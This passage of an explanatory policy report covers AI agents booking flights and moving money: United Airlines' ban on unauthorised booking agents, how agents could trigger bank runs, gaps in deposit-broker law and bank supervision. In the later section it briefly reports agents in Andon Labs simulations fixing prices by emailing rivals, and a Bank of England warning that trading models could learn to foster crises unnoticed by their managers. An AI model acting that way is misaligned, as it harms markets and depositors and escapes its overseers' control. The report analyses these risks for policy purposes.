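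United Airlines went further on 11 November and announced that it would bar unauthorised personal agents from its website and app and from booking through travel agencies. *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) cites the risks of shared passwords and unintended purchases, and notes that a person has to confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned items such as explosives. The check-in rule doesn't explain a ban on booking, since an agent could buy the ticket and leave check-in to the passenger.

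Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, reports a more commercial motive. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, wants to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers. According to Cross, United's new contract also lets it cancel any reservation that a banned agent makes. A traveller could therefore lose the right flight because of how the agent booked it, and might also lose the money spent on a non-refundable hotel.

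### When many agents move money at once

Financial supervisors worry that many agents may react to the same information at the same moment, a problem that individual refunds would not address. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how fast people can drain a bank even without agents. Better Markets notes that depositors withdrew about $42 billion in one day, a quarter of the bank's deposits, and had lined up roughly another $100 billion for the next morning. Agents managing company cash could withdraw it before anyone had read the news.

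AI agents might also start a bank run without any bad news. An agent told to earn the most interest could leave a sound bank because another one raised its rate. Banks can counter this to some extent by raising their own rates, though this reduces their profits. A higher rate is much less likely to keep depositors who think the bank is about to fail.

The danger depends on how many agents use the same model. A bank with $10 billion in deposits and $1.5 billion that it can pay out at once would run short if agents managed 20% of the deposits and withdrew all $2 billion. If the agents were divided equally among four models and only those on one model withdrew, the bank would have to pay out $500 million, which it could cover. In the British regulators' 2024 survey, the three largest suppliers provided over 40% of the AI models that financial firms used. However, agents on the same model would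 act differently if they had different instructions, and the survey doesn't cover the assistants that customers use.

US law already restricts deposits that brokers move from bank to bank in search of better terms, because this money can leave quickly. Well-capitalised banks may accept such deposits freely, while weaker ones need permission or are barred from accepting them. An agent that moves its user's savings acts much like a broker, but the rule probably does not cover it. The legal definition of a deposit broker excludes agents whose primary purpose is not to place deposits, and a personal assistant also does other tasks, such as booking restaurants. The bank might see only a customer's transfer, so neither the bank nor its supervisor would know how much of the bank's money could leave in response to the same signal. The law also regulates the banks that accept these deposits rather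 than the brokers, so supervisors would need new powers to set rules for agents.

Better Markets quotes a 2025 warning from the Bank of England that autonomous trading models could learn that they earn more in a crisis, and could then act to make crises more likely without their managers intending or noticing it. The price-fixing in Andon Labs' simulations shows that agents can find harmful ways to make money that nobody suggested to them. But pushing a large financial market into a crisis is much harder than e-mailing two rivals about the price of soda. If a trading agent did help cause a crisis, prosecutors might struggle to prove any offence that requires intent, because no person would have planned it.

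Better Markets worries that emergency measures, such as trading pauses and central bank loans, work too slowly to stop agents. The concern is stronger for bank deposits than for shares, because stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall far enough. Banks could slow a run with daily transfer limits or a delay on large withdrawals, though these would also delay agents' legitimate payments.

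Supervisors have written few rules specifically for agents. In April 2026 the US banking agencies revised their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, for the first time in 15 years. They left out generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving", and promised a separate request for information. Better Markets considers this an abdication of responsibility. Even if the guidance covered agents, it would apply only to the models that banks use, not to an assistant that a customer has told to find the best interest rate.
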